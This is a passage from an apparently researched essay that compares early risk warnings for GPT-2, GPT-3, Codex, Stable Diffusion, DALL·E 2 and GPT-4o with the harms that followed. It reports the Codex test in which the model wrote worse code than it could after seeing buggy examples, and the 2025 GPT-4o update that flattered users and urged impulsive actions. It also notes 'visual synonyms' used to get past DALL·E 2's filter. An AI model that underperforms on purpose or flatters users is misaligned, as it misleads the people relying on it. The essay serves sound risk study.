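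The GPT-3 researchers then used a method from computer security to consider who would misuse language models. They monitored forums where people discussed disinformation, malware and fraud. Members often talked about misuse after GPT-2's release, but the amount of talk rose and fell with media coverage, and the researchers found few experiments and no successful deployments. Well-funded groups, such as those working for governments, don't discuss their plans in public, so the researchers consulted professional threat analysts, who had seen no discernible change in these groups' operations since GPT-2's release.

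Brown and colleagues thought there had been little misuse because the models were still too unreliable. A disinformation bot that writes nonsense 1% of the time still needs a person to check its posts, which limits how far the operation can grow. They expected researchers to eventually build more consistent and controllable models, which would attract more interest from malicious users. This forecast is better than the one for GPT-2 because it includes a condition that others could check.

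For the section on bias, the researchers gave GPT-3 sentences such as "The detective was a" and compared the probability that the next word would indicate a man or a woman. Male words were more likely for 83% of the 388 occupations tested. The average of log(P(female)/P(male)) across all occupations, which is negative when male words are more likely, was −1.11 for the plain sentence and −2.14 with "competent" before the occupation. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, male words were typically about three times as likely as female ones in the plain sentence and more than eight times as likely with "competent". Adding "incompetent" instead hardly changed the plain result.

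"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, reports tests for racial and religious bias. In the race test, seven models of different sizes described people of different races, and the researchers scored the words for positive or negative sentiment. Descriptions of Black people scored lowest in five of the seven models. The paper warns that a passage about slavery would lower the score even if the passage wasn't prejudiced. In the religion test, words such as "violent" and "terrorism" appeared more often with Islam than with other faiths.

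The GPT-3 paper's discussion of energy is brief and fairly reassuring. Training GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), compared with tens for GPT-2. But generating 100 pages with the trained model used only about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, so Brown and colleagues argued that heavy use would spread the energy used in training over many outputs. The paper gives no figure for carbon emissions.

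The GPT-3 paper's long impact section omits jobs, copyright and the model's tendency to invent facts. The separate limitations section doesn't cover these either, although it warns that GPT-3 contradicts itself and loses coherence over long passages. Jobs were probably not left out because the issue was unknown. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants at a workshop on GPT-3, held less than a year later, discussed which jobs language models should automate and who should decide.

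### Codex and a wider list of hazards

Codex was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on public code. It became the basis of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. OpenAI's staff prepared for Codex with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which covers technical, social, political and economic hazards and compares the model's ability to follow complex instructions with a human's.

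The risk section of *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) covers over-reliance, misalignment, bias, labour, security, the environment and law. Four appendices give more detail.

| Risk | Treatment | What the Codex team reported |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Named | Keeping users vigilant may become harder as the model improves |
| Misalignment | Tested | The model wrote worse code than it could when its prompt contained bugs |
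| Bias | Tested | Code for sorting people by race often offered very few categories, in some cases only "white", "black" or "none" |
| Jobs | Named | Later models might displace some programmers, or make them more productive |
| Security | Tested | The model often chose insecure encryption settings, but gave malware writers little help |
| Environment | Named | Demand for computing could grow far beyond what training had used |
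| Law | Tested | Under 0.1% of outputs appeared to match training code |

The misalignment test is an early example of a now common kind of experiment. The Codex team called a model misaligned if it could do what users want, and could tell the difference, but did something else. To test for this, they gave Codex three solved problems followed by a new one. In some runs the three solutions were correct, and in others each contained a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code anyway helped only a little. The researchers concluded that Codex was imitating the quality of the code in its prompt, and they expected such behaviour to become more dangerous in stronger models.

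"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" tested the security of Codex's output by asking it for code to create encryption keys and collecting about 30,000 samples. The paper counted only settings that experts agree are unsafe, such as RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits, and found them in a significant fraction of cases. It also tested whether Codex could help with attacks. Codex struggled to write code for breaking into databases but easily wrote code to encrypt every file in a folder, which is a component of ransomware. The paper concluded that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware, but it expected more capable models to do so.

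The legal section is much less thorough. The Codex paper says that training on public code had "previously been identified" as fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. It cites OpenAI's own 2019 submission to the US Patent and Trademark Office. The 0.1% figure comes from a study by an employee of GitHub, which was about to sell Copilot. Both claims come from interested parties, though that doesn't make them wrong. The section also doesn't mention open-source licences, which often let anyone reuse code on condition that they credit its author.

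### What OpenAI caught people doing

From June 2020, OpenAI let outside developers use GPT-3 through an interface while keeping the model on its own servers, so it could set rules, watch for violations and cut off people who broke them. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people who tried to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it hadn't expected or hadn't expected to be so common.

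OpenAI initially designed its rules and detection around the risks that research had suggested, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex. Some misuses turned out to be more prominent than expected, and OpenAI gave the examples of spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

The GPT-2 announcement and the GPT-3 paper both correctly predicted spam, but OpenAI ranked the risks wrongly by paying more attention to propaganda. The racist role-play is closer to a miss. Brown and colleagues measured racial bias carefully, but treated it as something the model might produce without being asked. They did not list users who would request racist text.

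OpenAI explains in a footnote that it capped the length of GPT-3's output because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study of longer texts then showed that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts that amplify misleading content or draw attention to it might be the greater danger.

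According to another footnote, existing tests of language models are too narrow, and its example is a test that measures only occupational gender bias. The GPT-3 paper's main test for gender bias was of this kind, although Brown and colleagues also ran others and called their analysis preliminary.

The retrospective is unusually frank for a company document, but it doesn't include counts for each type of misuse, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much more common medical spam was than propaganda. It also covers only the misuse that OpenAI detected. A government running a secret influence campaign in 2021 would have had good reason to avoid a service whose logs an American company read. The small number of influence operations may therefore reflect OpenAI's controls as much as a lack of interest.

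### The later record

Most of the harms below involve ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, or other successors of these models. Counting them is fair because OpenAI wrote about where the technology was heading, not only about one model, although warnings that came true through later models were early.

The GPT-3 paper's clearest correct prediction was student cheating, though it gave the subject only four words in a list and tested nothing related to it. In June 2025 the *Guardian* reported almost 7,000 proven cases of cheating with AI at British universities in the 2023–24 academic year, or 5.1 per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. Proven cases are surely a small part of the total. The Codex paper came close to predicting cheating when it said that the model would do well on interview-style questions and that employers might rethink how they screen programmers.

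Influence operations have also occurred, but on a smaller scale than the attention to them suggested. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience through its models. Wack and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a website with links to Russia that began using an OpenAI model in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found them as persuasive as its earlier ones. These were full articles, so the fear of long texts behind OpenAI's caps had some basis.

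Neither the GPT-2 paper nor the GPT-3 paper foresaw invented legal citations. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database of such incidents in courts around the world had passed 500 entries by November 2025. The GPT-3 paper did list "abuse of legal and governmental processes", but it meant deliberate abuse, and the New York lawyers believed the cases were real. An analysis that starts with malicious users tends to overlook the harm caused by people who trust the model.

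The paper on Galactica, Meta's language model for science, named this problem, but naming it wasn't enough. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, acknowledged the risk of "hallucination", in which a model blends pieces of information into something false, and noted that smaller versions were prone to it when they cited papers by title. But their limitations section mentions only a bias towards popular papers, and the need to verify the model's output appears under future work. Meta put a public demo online with the paper in November 2022. Users soon obtained what Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, called "alarmingly plausible nonsense", and the team paused the demo within three days, as *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reported. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, blamed the hostile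 reaction on Twitter, according to Gizmodo. A year later, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes on his blog, the project's lead author gave a different account. He said that the eight-person team had known what critics might say, but was overstretched and released the demo "without checks".

The copyright dispute over Codex is unresolved. In November 2022 a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. They complained mainly that Copilot reproduced open-source code without the credit its licences required, an issue the Codex paper did not mention. In 2024 the judge dismissed a central claim, partly because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their work, and later allowed an appeal. The broader claim that training is fair use has had some support, but no court has settled it for good. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*,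 published by the *Rio Times* in November 2026, reports that two Californian judges found fair use for AI companies in June 2025, although one of them said that such copying would often be illegal.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. By March 2022 OpenAI was reporting that its models had changed work such as copywriting, sometimes contributing to job losses and sometimes to new jobs. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers did not foresee this effect, though it was limited to some kinds of work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the same researchers put the employment of people that age in the jobs most exposed to AI 19% below that of their peers. But Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially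 cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure, as Head Topics reported in November 2026. The Codex team's forecast that some roles might disappear while other engineers became more efficient fits both sets of findings, partly because it was so cautious.

| Harm | GPT-2 announcement | GPT-3 paper | Codex paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student cheating | Miss | Hit | Not scored |
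| Influence operations | Hit | Hit | Not scored |
| Invented legal citations | Miss | Miss | Not scored |
| Copyright in code | Not scored | Not scored | Open warning |
| Loss of jobs | Miss | Miss | Open warning |

### Exaggerated, or right but early?

Critics who thought the early warnings were exaggerated have a good case against withholding GPT-2. Its full release led to no known wave of fake news, and OpenAI's monitoring found that discussion of misuse followed news coverage. If publicity about a danger makes people interested in exploiting it, prominent warnings may do some harm. Fear of propaganda also led OpenAI to pay less attention to more mundane abuses such as medical spam.

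Every misuse on OpenAI's 2019 list was plausible, and the models improved faster than most people expected, which supports calling the warning "right but early". But the warning gave no date, so its defenders could have called it early even if no fake news written by GPT-2 had appeared by 2030. Critics in 2019 were arguing about whether to release GPT-2 in particular, and ChatGPT's later success does little to settle that question.

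This objection applies less to the GPT-3 paper than to the GPT-2 announcement. Brown and colleagues said that less skilled users were not an immediate threat because the model's output was unreliable, and predicted that their interest would grow as reliability improved. Both the lack of much misuse in 2020 and the misuse that came later fit that account. OpenAI therefore overestimated the overall risk from GPT-2 and was about right about its successors, but its view of who would misuse them was too narrow. It focused mainly on propagandists and criminals, while much of the trouble came from students who handed in generated essays and lawyers who didn't check generated citations.

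## Image generators: sexual deepfakes, artists' work and training data

In 2022 two systems made it easy to turn a written description into a realistic picture. OpenAI presented DALL·E 2 in April and ran it on its own servers. In August the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as a file that anyone could download and modify. The paper that introduced Stable Diffusion's method had warned in December 2021 that fake images affect women in particular. That harm soon became widespread, mostly through Stable Diffusion and tools built on it.

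### Three documents

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, described a way to generate images with less computation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture appears. A latent diffusion model does this on a compressed form of the picture. Stable Diffusion, for example, compresses a 512-by-512-pixel image from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, so each step handles 48 times fewer numbers.

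"High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models" discusses societal impact in three short paragraphs. Rombach and colleagues write that cheaper models would "democratize" research on image generation but would also make it easier to spread manipulated pictures, misinformation and spam. They call deepfakes a common problem and add that "women in particular are disproportionately affected by it". They also warn that models can reveal private training data and worsen existing biases.

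The sentence about women doesn't mention sex, though readers who knew the subject would have understood that it was implied. Tools for "undressing" people in photographs had been spreading since 2017, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Rombach and colleagues' paper therefore passes the lenient test that Hecht and colleagues proposed, which asks authors to address harms already in the news. But their forecast was modest, since they expected manipulation to become easier without saying that a few photographs of any private person would soon be enough for it.

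Two of them, Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, later wrote the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* for CompVis, their research group. They copied its section on misuse from the card for DALL·E Mini, another image generator, and noted that it applied equally to their own model. The misuses listed include impersonating people without their consent and "sexual content without consent of the people who might see it". The second entry covers the consent of the viewer, not that of the person in the picture, so a reader has to combine the two to arrive at a sexual deepfake.

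OpenAI's system card for DALL·E 2 covered more risks. Fawzi's *DALL·E 2*, a newsletter article from the time, lists the card's six headings: explicit content, bias, harassment and exploitation, disinformation, economic effects, and copyright and trademarks. Before the launch, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). Testing revealed "visual synonyms", harmless words that produce a forbidden picture. For example, DALL·E 2 refused to draw a man with blood all over his shirt but would draw him covered in ketchup.

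| Risk | Latent diffusion paper (2021) | DALL·E 2 card (April 2022) | Stable Diffusion card (August 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Named only as deepfakes that affect women | Named under explicit content and harassment | Named in part, as impersonation and unwanted sexual content |
| Child abuse material | Omitted | No heading of its own | Omitted |
| Bias | Named | Tested, with examples such as lawyers and flight attendants | Named |
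| Disinformation | Named | Named | Named |
| Copyright | Omitted | Named, for logos and characters | Named, as misconduct by users |
| Artists' income | Omitted | Named | Omitted |
| Content of the training set | Named, as leaks of personal data | Named; OpenAI filtered out sexual and violent images | Named, as adult material and duplicates |

Disinformation and bias are the only risks that all three documents name plainly. The current NeurIPS checklist for authors, which *UltraDiff* (2026) reproduces, still singles out disinformation. It says researchers may legitimately point out that better image generators could produce "Deepfakes for disinformation". None of the checklist's examples of misuse involves sexual images, the best-documented harm from these models.

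### Copyright and artists' income

The latent diffusion paper does not mention copyright or artists' income. The Stable Diffusion card mentions copyright twice, both times as something users might infringe by sharing protected material or altered versions of it. It does not mention the people whose pictures the developers used for training, and it lists generating artworks as an intended use without mentioning the people who already made them.

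In its card for DALL·E 2, OpenAI said that the system could take over some of the work of designers, photographers, models and artists, and that it could generate trademarked logos and copyrighted characters. The discussion was brief, but it identified who might be harmed, which the GPT-3 paper had not done for writers two years earlier.

In a post on DALL·E 2's training data, OpenAI also reported that an earlier internal model sometimes reproduced training images exactly, which raised questions of copyright, ownership and privacy. To measure this part of the copyright problem, staff gave the model 50,000 captions from its training set and compared each result with the original picture. They found a few hundred copies, nearly all of simple graphics that appeared many times in the data with small variations. Staff then removed near-duplicates, which cut the dataset by almost a quarter. A model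 trained on the smaller dataset produced no copies in the same test, and people slightly preferred its pictures.

Stable Diffusion's developers did not remove duplicates in this way. Their model card acknowledges "some degree of memorization" and links to a search tool that may help detect it. A perfect score on OpenAI's test would not address the artists' main complaint, because many of them object to companies training on their work without permission or payment, whether or not the model copies a picture.

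The group behind latent diffusion later discussed this complaint in the October 2022 version of *Semi-Parametric Neural Image Synthesis* (2022), which presents an image generator that looks up similar pictures in a database as it works. The paper calls the ethics of training on original digital artwork "an open question". Because the retrieved pictures visibly affect the result, the researchers suggest that an online service could automatically pay the pictures' creators for each image. That version appeared two months after Stable Diffusion's release, so it isn't evidence that the group foresaw the complaint. In its NeurIPS checklist, the researchers answered "no" when asked whether they had discussed consent from the people whose data they used.

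Artists and picture agencies soon sued AI companies. *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2023) cites a January 2023 Reuters report on lawsuits accusing AI companies of misusing copyrighted work and a February 2023 Reuters report on Getty Images' suit against Stability AI. In August 2024 a federal judge in California allowed artists' central copyright claims against Stability AI and other companies to proceed. In November 2025 the High Court in London largely rejected Getty's British case and held that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about training, so the court did not decide whether training on copyrighted work requires permission.

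OpenAI's warning about copyright in images therefore remains unresolved, as does its warning about the code used to train Codex. The Stable Diffusion documents count as neither a hit nor a clear miss, because courts have not yet decided whether the training was unlawful. The lawsuits are also poor evidence of how image generators affect artists' income. They concern the use of existing pictures, but an illustrator may lose commissions to a model that was not trained on any of their work.

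### Two ways to release a model

The bigger difference between OpenAI and Stability AI was what they did about the risks. OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data before it trained DALL·E 2. It blocked requests that broke its rules and tried to prevent realistic images of real people's faces. It also limited the first release to trusted users, as the outside testers had recommended. About 400 people had access at the start, according to Vox.

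The filtering also increased gender bias. OpenAI compared two versions of an earlier image model, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. When asked for a chief executive, the unfiltered version mostly drew men, and the filtered one drew men almost exclusively. The filter had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% but that of "man" by only 6%, probably because the data showed women in sexual contexts more often. OpenAI then gave some of the remaining images more weight in training, which nearly closed this gap. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* discussed the same trade-off a year later.

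As precautions, Stability AI also ran a beta test, attached a licence with rules on use and included a filter for sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues consider these measures largely useless. Anyone who had downloaded the model could easily switch off the filter, and the company had no practical way to enforce its rules on private computers. They found no public report that the company had tested the model for sexual deepfakes. The model was also trained on LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of links to captioned images, which contained a lot of pornography. In their model card, the developers acknowledge the adult material and warn against use in products without further safeguards.

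Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used DALL·E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people, though other researchers got some explicit images past its safeguards. By May 2022 users had created more than 3 million images, and OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those downloaded or shared, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). That figure is weak evidence on its own, because OpenAI chose the users and did the counting. The contrast with Stable Diffusion is stronger evidence, although the two models differed in too many ways for a controlled comparison.

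"High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models" identified the danger to women four months before OpenAI published its card. The warning didn't lead to a careful release, because a company led the release and nothing obliged it to respond to the researchers' concerns. OpenAI both examined the risks and controlled access, so it could act on its testers' advice. But Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some researchers were keen to publish because others were catching up.

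OpenAI's card also gave the less familiar warning that the limited preview, even if it did no direct harm, might encourage others to invest in similar technology. Stable Diffusion appeared four months later, which fits the warning. But latent diffusion, the method it uses, was older than DALL·E 2, and the method's developers might well have released a model anyway.

### From one model to many tools

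At first, Stable Diffusion could not reliably draw a private person, and abuse mostly involved celebrities. This changed in September 2022 with DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a model a new face or object from three to five photographs. Others then trained versions on pornography and built simple interfaces. Dozens of "nudify" apps followed, which let users without technical skill create sexual deepfakes within minutes, according to Kamachee and colleagues.

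They also collected figures on the growth of this abuse:

- 34 providers of non-consensual synthetic intimate images attracted more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023.
- 52 Telegram groups that gave access to such services had at least a million users.
- Reports involving generative AI to the main American hotline for child exploitation rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024.

The hotline figure includes grooming guides and other material, and may partly reflect better detection. Many visitors to the nudify sites may never have made an image. Still, all three figures indicate a large market. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined 2,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes and found that 96% targeted identifiable women, with no sign that any had consented. The paper also reports that 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected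 with their school.

If a correct prediction must specify who does what to whom, the latent diffusion paper's sentence on deepfakes and women counts as one. The Stable Diffusion card counts as a weaker one, because it never describes sexual content that depicts an unwilling person.

Kamachee and colleagues see the pattern repeating with video. They searched online communities for mentions of ten popular video models that anyone can download. Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 16% of the model mentions in ordinary Reddit communities but 40% in pornographic ones. These searches measure interest in pornography generally, so the researchers had to assume that sexual deepfakes follow the same pattern. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported a 26,362% rise in realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse between 2024 and 2025, though a percentage that large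 means there were very few to begin with.

### Abuse material in the training data

In December 2023 researchers at Stanford University found that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reported that they had identified 3,226 suspected cases, and that outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. The images came from a wide range of sources, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

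Until then, specialists had believed that image generators produced such material by combining adult pornography with innocent photographs of children, according to Fortune (2023). The discovery added a second route but didn't show how much each contributed. A few thousand images in a collection of billions may have had little influence on the models. Even so, possessing these images is illegal, and every further copy harms the children in them.

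LAION, the German nonprofit behind the dataset, had said it used "rigorous filters" to remove illegal content. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, told Fortune that child safety "is not an issue people necessarily think about when starting their projects". He thought enthusiasts with little experience of safety measures had built the original dataset.

This is a clear miss for both Stable Diffusion documents, and a failure of imagination of the kind Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford describe. The developers had most of the relevant facts. They knew that the images came from the open web and included pornography, and they disclosed this in the card. But they apparently didn't ask whether some of that pornography showed children.

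LAION took down LAION-5B and the smaller LAION-400M, which Rombach and colleagues had used to train the text-to-image model in their paper. It later republished LAION-5B with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). Removing the links did not change models already trained on the original dataset.

### The case for open release

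Rombach and colleagues released Stable Diffusion openly because they wanted people without a large company's computers to be able to study and use image generators. *Semi-Parametric Neural Image Synthesis* argues that only a few institutions can afford to train large models, and that if they keep them private, nobody else can fully explore what the models do or how they are biased. In a footnote, the group complains that developers often cite possible misuse as a reason to withhold a model. They knew about the harm, since the same passage names "undressing" apps as a notorious misuse, but they thought secrecy was worse.

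The LAION case is good evidence for their side. Thiel could search the dataset because LAION had published it, and LAION could then remove the links. Outsiders can't inspect the hundreds of millions of captioned internet pictures OpenAI used to train DALL·E 2, so they have to trust the company's account of its filters. Researchers could also examine Stable Diffusion's safety filter, find its weaknesses and look for better methods. The model card lists research on safe deployment first among the model's possible uses.

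This argument supports publishing models and data, but it doesn't explain why the developers published a model trained on pornography. Four months earlier, OpenAI had shown that filtering was practical, using deliberately strict filters that removed only about 5% of the data. Kamachee and colleagues ask developers to filter the data and add hard-to-remove safeguards before publishing, but don't call for an end to open release. They accept that determined users will defeat any protection, but argue that making misuse slower and harder still reduces it. This seems right for nudify apps, whose appeal depends on being quick and easy to use.

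Most abuse seems to depend on a handful of popular models, so the choices of a few developers probably matter a great deal. A stronger reply is that somebody else would soon have published an unfiltered model anyway, which may be true, but nobody can test it.

### Grok and the European ban

Keeping a model on a company's servers does not by itself prevent abuse. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on social media, where one post reportedly reached 47 million views. Microsoft responded by tightening the safeguards on its image tool, Designer. A larger episode involved Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX.

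Grok answers users in public on the social network X. From 2025, people could reply to someone's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture. Users also asked for transparent clothing and sexual poses. Most targets were women and girls, and some were minors. After an international outcry, xAI restricted image generation to paying users on 9 January 2026. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia the day after.

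xAI had already named the risk. Its acceptable use policy prohibited users from depicting real people in a pornographic manner and from sexualising children. But the policy was a rule for users, not an assessment of what Grok would do if they ignored it, and it contained no test results. It also left a gap, because a picture of a stranger in a bikini may not count as pornography. The company ran the model itself and could block such requests at any time, which Stability AI could not do once people had downloaded Stable Diffusion. In this case the warning, the technical means and the authority to act all belonged to one company, and it still acted only after the images had spread.

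The European Union has since banned AI nudification apps. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Lawmakers added it to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, through an amendment that took effect in July. The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the *National Law Review*. The ban came five years after Rombach and colleagues published their sentence about women. Regulators will find the ban easier to enforce against a company that sells an app than against someone who runs a modified copy of Stable Diffusion at home.

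## GPT-4 and GPT-4o: the warning about emotional reliance

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o, a faster model that can also listen and speak, in May 2024. Both powered ChatGPT. OpenAI warned in GPT-4o's system card that people might come to rely on the model emotionally, but it published no test results on this until October 2025, two months after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company.

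### Twelve risks and more than 50 experts

In the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI explored 12 areas of risk: hallucinations, harmful content, unequal treatment of different groups, disinformation and influence operations, the spread of weapons, privacy, cybersecurity, risky emergent behaviours, interactions with other systems, economic impacts, acceleration of the race between AI developers, and overreliance. The list includes hallucinations and economic impacts, which the GPT-3 statement had left out, but like that statement it omits copyright.

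The GPT-4 System Card used "overreliance" mostly to mean trusting wrong answers. OpenAI argued that hallucinations can become more dangerous as a model becomes more accurate, because users who find it right on familiar subjects start to trust it on others. The New York lawyers fined in June 2023 had trusted cases that ChatGPT invented, so this warning counts as correct. The warning was easier to make than it would have been in 2020, because people had already seen ChatGPT invent facts.

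OpenAI chose the areas for expert testing partly from risks seen in earlier AI systems and partly from subjects that increasingly interested users. Both criteria are sensible, but they rely on what has already been observed. A harm that develops only after millions of people have talked to a chatbot for months can't meet either criterion until it has begun.

From August 2022, more than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red teaming. Their fields were mainly fairness, alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. Psychology and psychiatry are not listed, although some of the healthcare experts may have known them.

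OpenAI acknowledged that the testers tended to have advanced degrees or industry experience, and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought the way it recruited them probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

Testers got an early version of GPT-4 to give advice on self-harm or encourage it, and OpenAI built automated tests for such answers and trained the model to refuse. These tests use prompts designed to draw out a forbidden answer, so they wouldn't catch a chatbot that answers each message acceptably but, over several weeks, becomes a lonely person's only confidant.

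In a footnote, the GPT-4 Technical Report describes sycophancy as repeating back a user's preferred answer and cites research showing that it can get worse as models grow. The footnote is attached to a sentence about social biases and worldviews, and it doesn't predict that sycophancy would harm anyone. But researchers must have measured sycophancy to find that it grew with model size, so a way to test for it existed by March 2023.

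### The warning in the GPT-4o card

OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card* on 8 August 2024, about three months after adding the model to ChatGPT. More than 100 outside testers from 29 countries had examined the model. This time their fields included psychology, and they looked for problems caused by anthropomorphism, the tendency to treat a machine as if it were human.

During early tests, OpenAI noticed people using language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." These cases seemed benign, but OpenAI said it intended to study the subject further, including the effects over longer periods. It thought users might form social relationships with the model and need other people less, which could help the lonely but might damage healthy relationships. It also wrote that a model that completes tasks and remembers personal details makes an attractive product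 and may create dependence.

This forecast is fairly precise because it describes who would be affected, what would happen to them and which features might contribute. It does not mention suicide, delusions or sycophancy. It also attributes much of the danger to the model's human-sounding voice, whereas the best-known later cases involve typed conversations.

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues had already listed unsafe reliance on human-like chatbots as an "anticipated" risk. In their example, someone who feels anxious and sad asks for a therapist or a friend, and the chatbot claims to be a fully qualified therapist.

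The GPT-4o system card devotes about 330 words to emotional reliance, roughly as many as to its cybersecurity and biological tests combined, but it offers little evidence for its warning.

| Risk | What OpenAI did | Could the result block release? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Set 172 hacking tasks; GPT-4o solved 19% at high-school level and almost none above it | Yes |
| Biological threats | Compared people who had help from GPT-4o with people who had help from the internet | Yes |
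| Persuasion | Measured changes in people's political opinions | Yes |
| Autonomy | Ran 100 trials of tasks that a model would need to copy itself; none succeeded | Yes |
| Medical knowledge | Ran 22 tests | No |
| Emotional reliance | Noted remarks that people made during testing | No |

The last column follows from OpenAI's safety framework. Under that framework, OpenAI could not release a model rated "high" in any of four categories until safeguards lowered the rating to "medium". The categories were cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Emotional reliance was not among them, so no finding about it, however bad, could have blocked a release under this rule.

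OpenAI's persuasion study is the closest comparison to its warning about emotional reliance, because both concerned how a conversation affects the user. To study the persuasiveness of the model's voice, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people and asked for their opinions again a week later. It had registered its risk thresholds in advance, and GPT-4o's text narrowly crossed into "medium" risk. For emotional reliance, OpenAI published one quoted remark and did not report how often people said similar things.

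### The update of April 2025

By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. It wrote system cards only for big new launches, so the August 2024 card described an earlier version of the model.

One of the updates, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made GPT-4o flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed the problem, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

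The problem arose during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The company believed that this signal, together with other changes that had looked good individually, weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse, which fits the warning about memory in the GPT-4o card.

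OpenAI also explained why its checks had missed the change. The new version did well on automated tests of behaviour, but none of those OpenAI used before a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though staff also checked answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt that it was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this "the wrong call".

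A trial that measures which version people prefer is poorly suited to finding sycophancy, because if they enjoy flattery, the more sycophantic version will score better. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no pre-launch test for it.

OpenAI added that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. This growth may well have surprised OpenAI, but it had warned about emotional dependence nine months before, and it had begun the research it promised. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which OpenAI wrote with the MIT Media Lab, includes a four-week randomised trial with nearly 1,000 people. People who used the chatbot very heavily reported more dependence, although they may have used it more because they were already dependent.

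OpenAI said its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of its launch process. So the failure was mostly organisational. Staff had imagined the harm and found ways to study it, but the people deciding whether to release an update did not have to look at the results.

In the same post, OpenAI promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good.

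### Attachment, distress and the lawsuits

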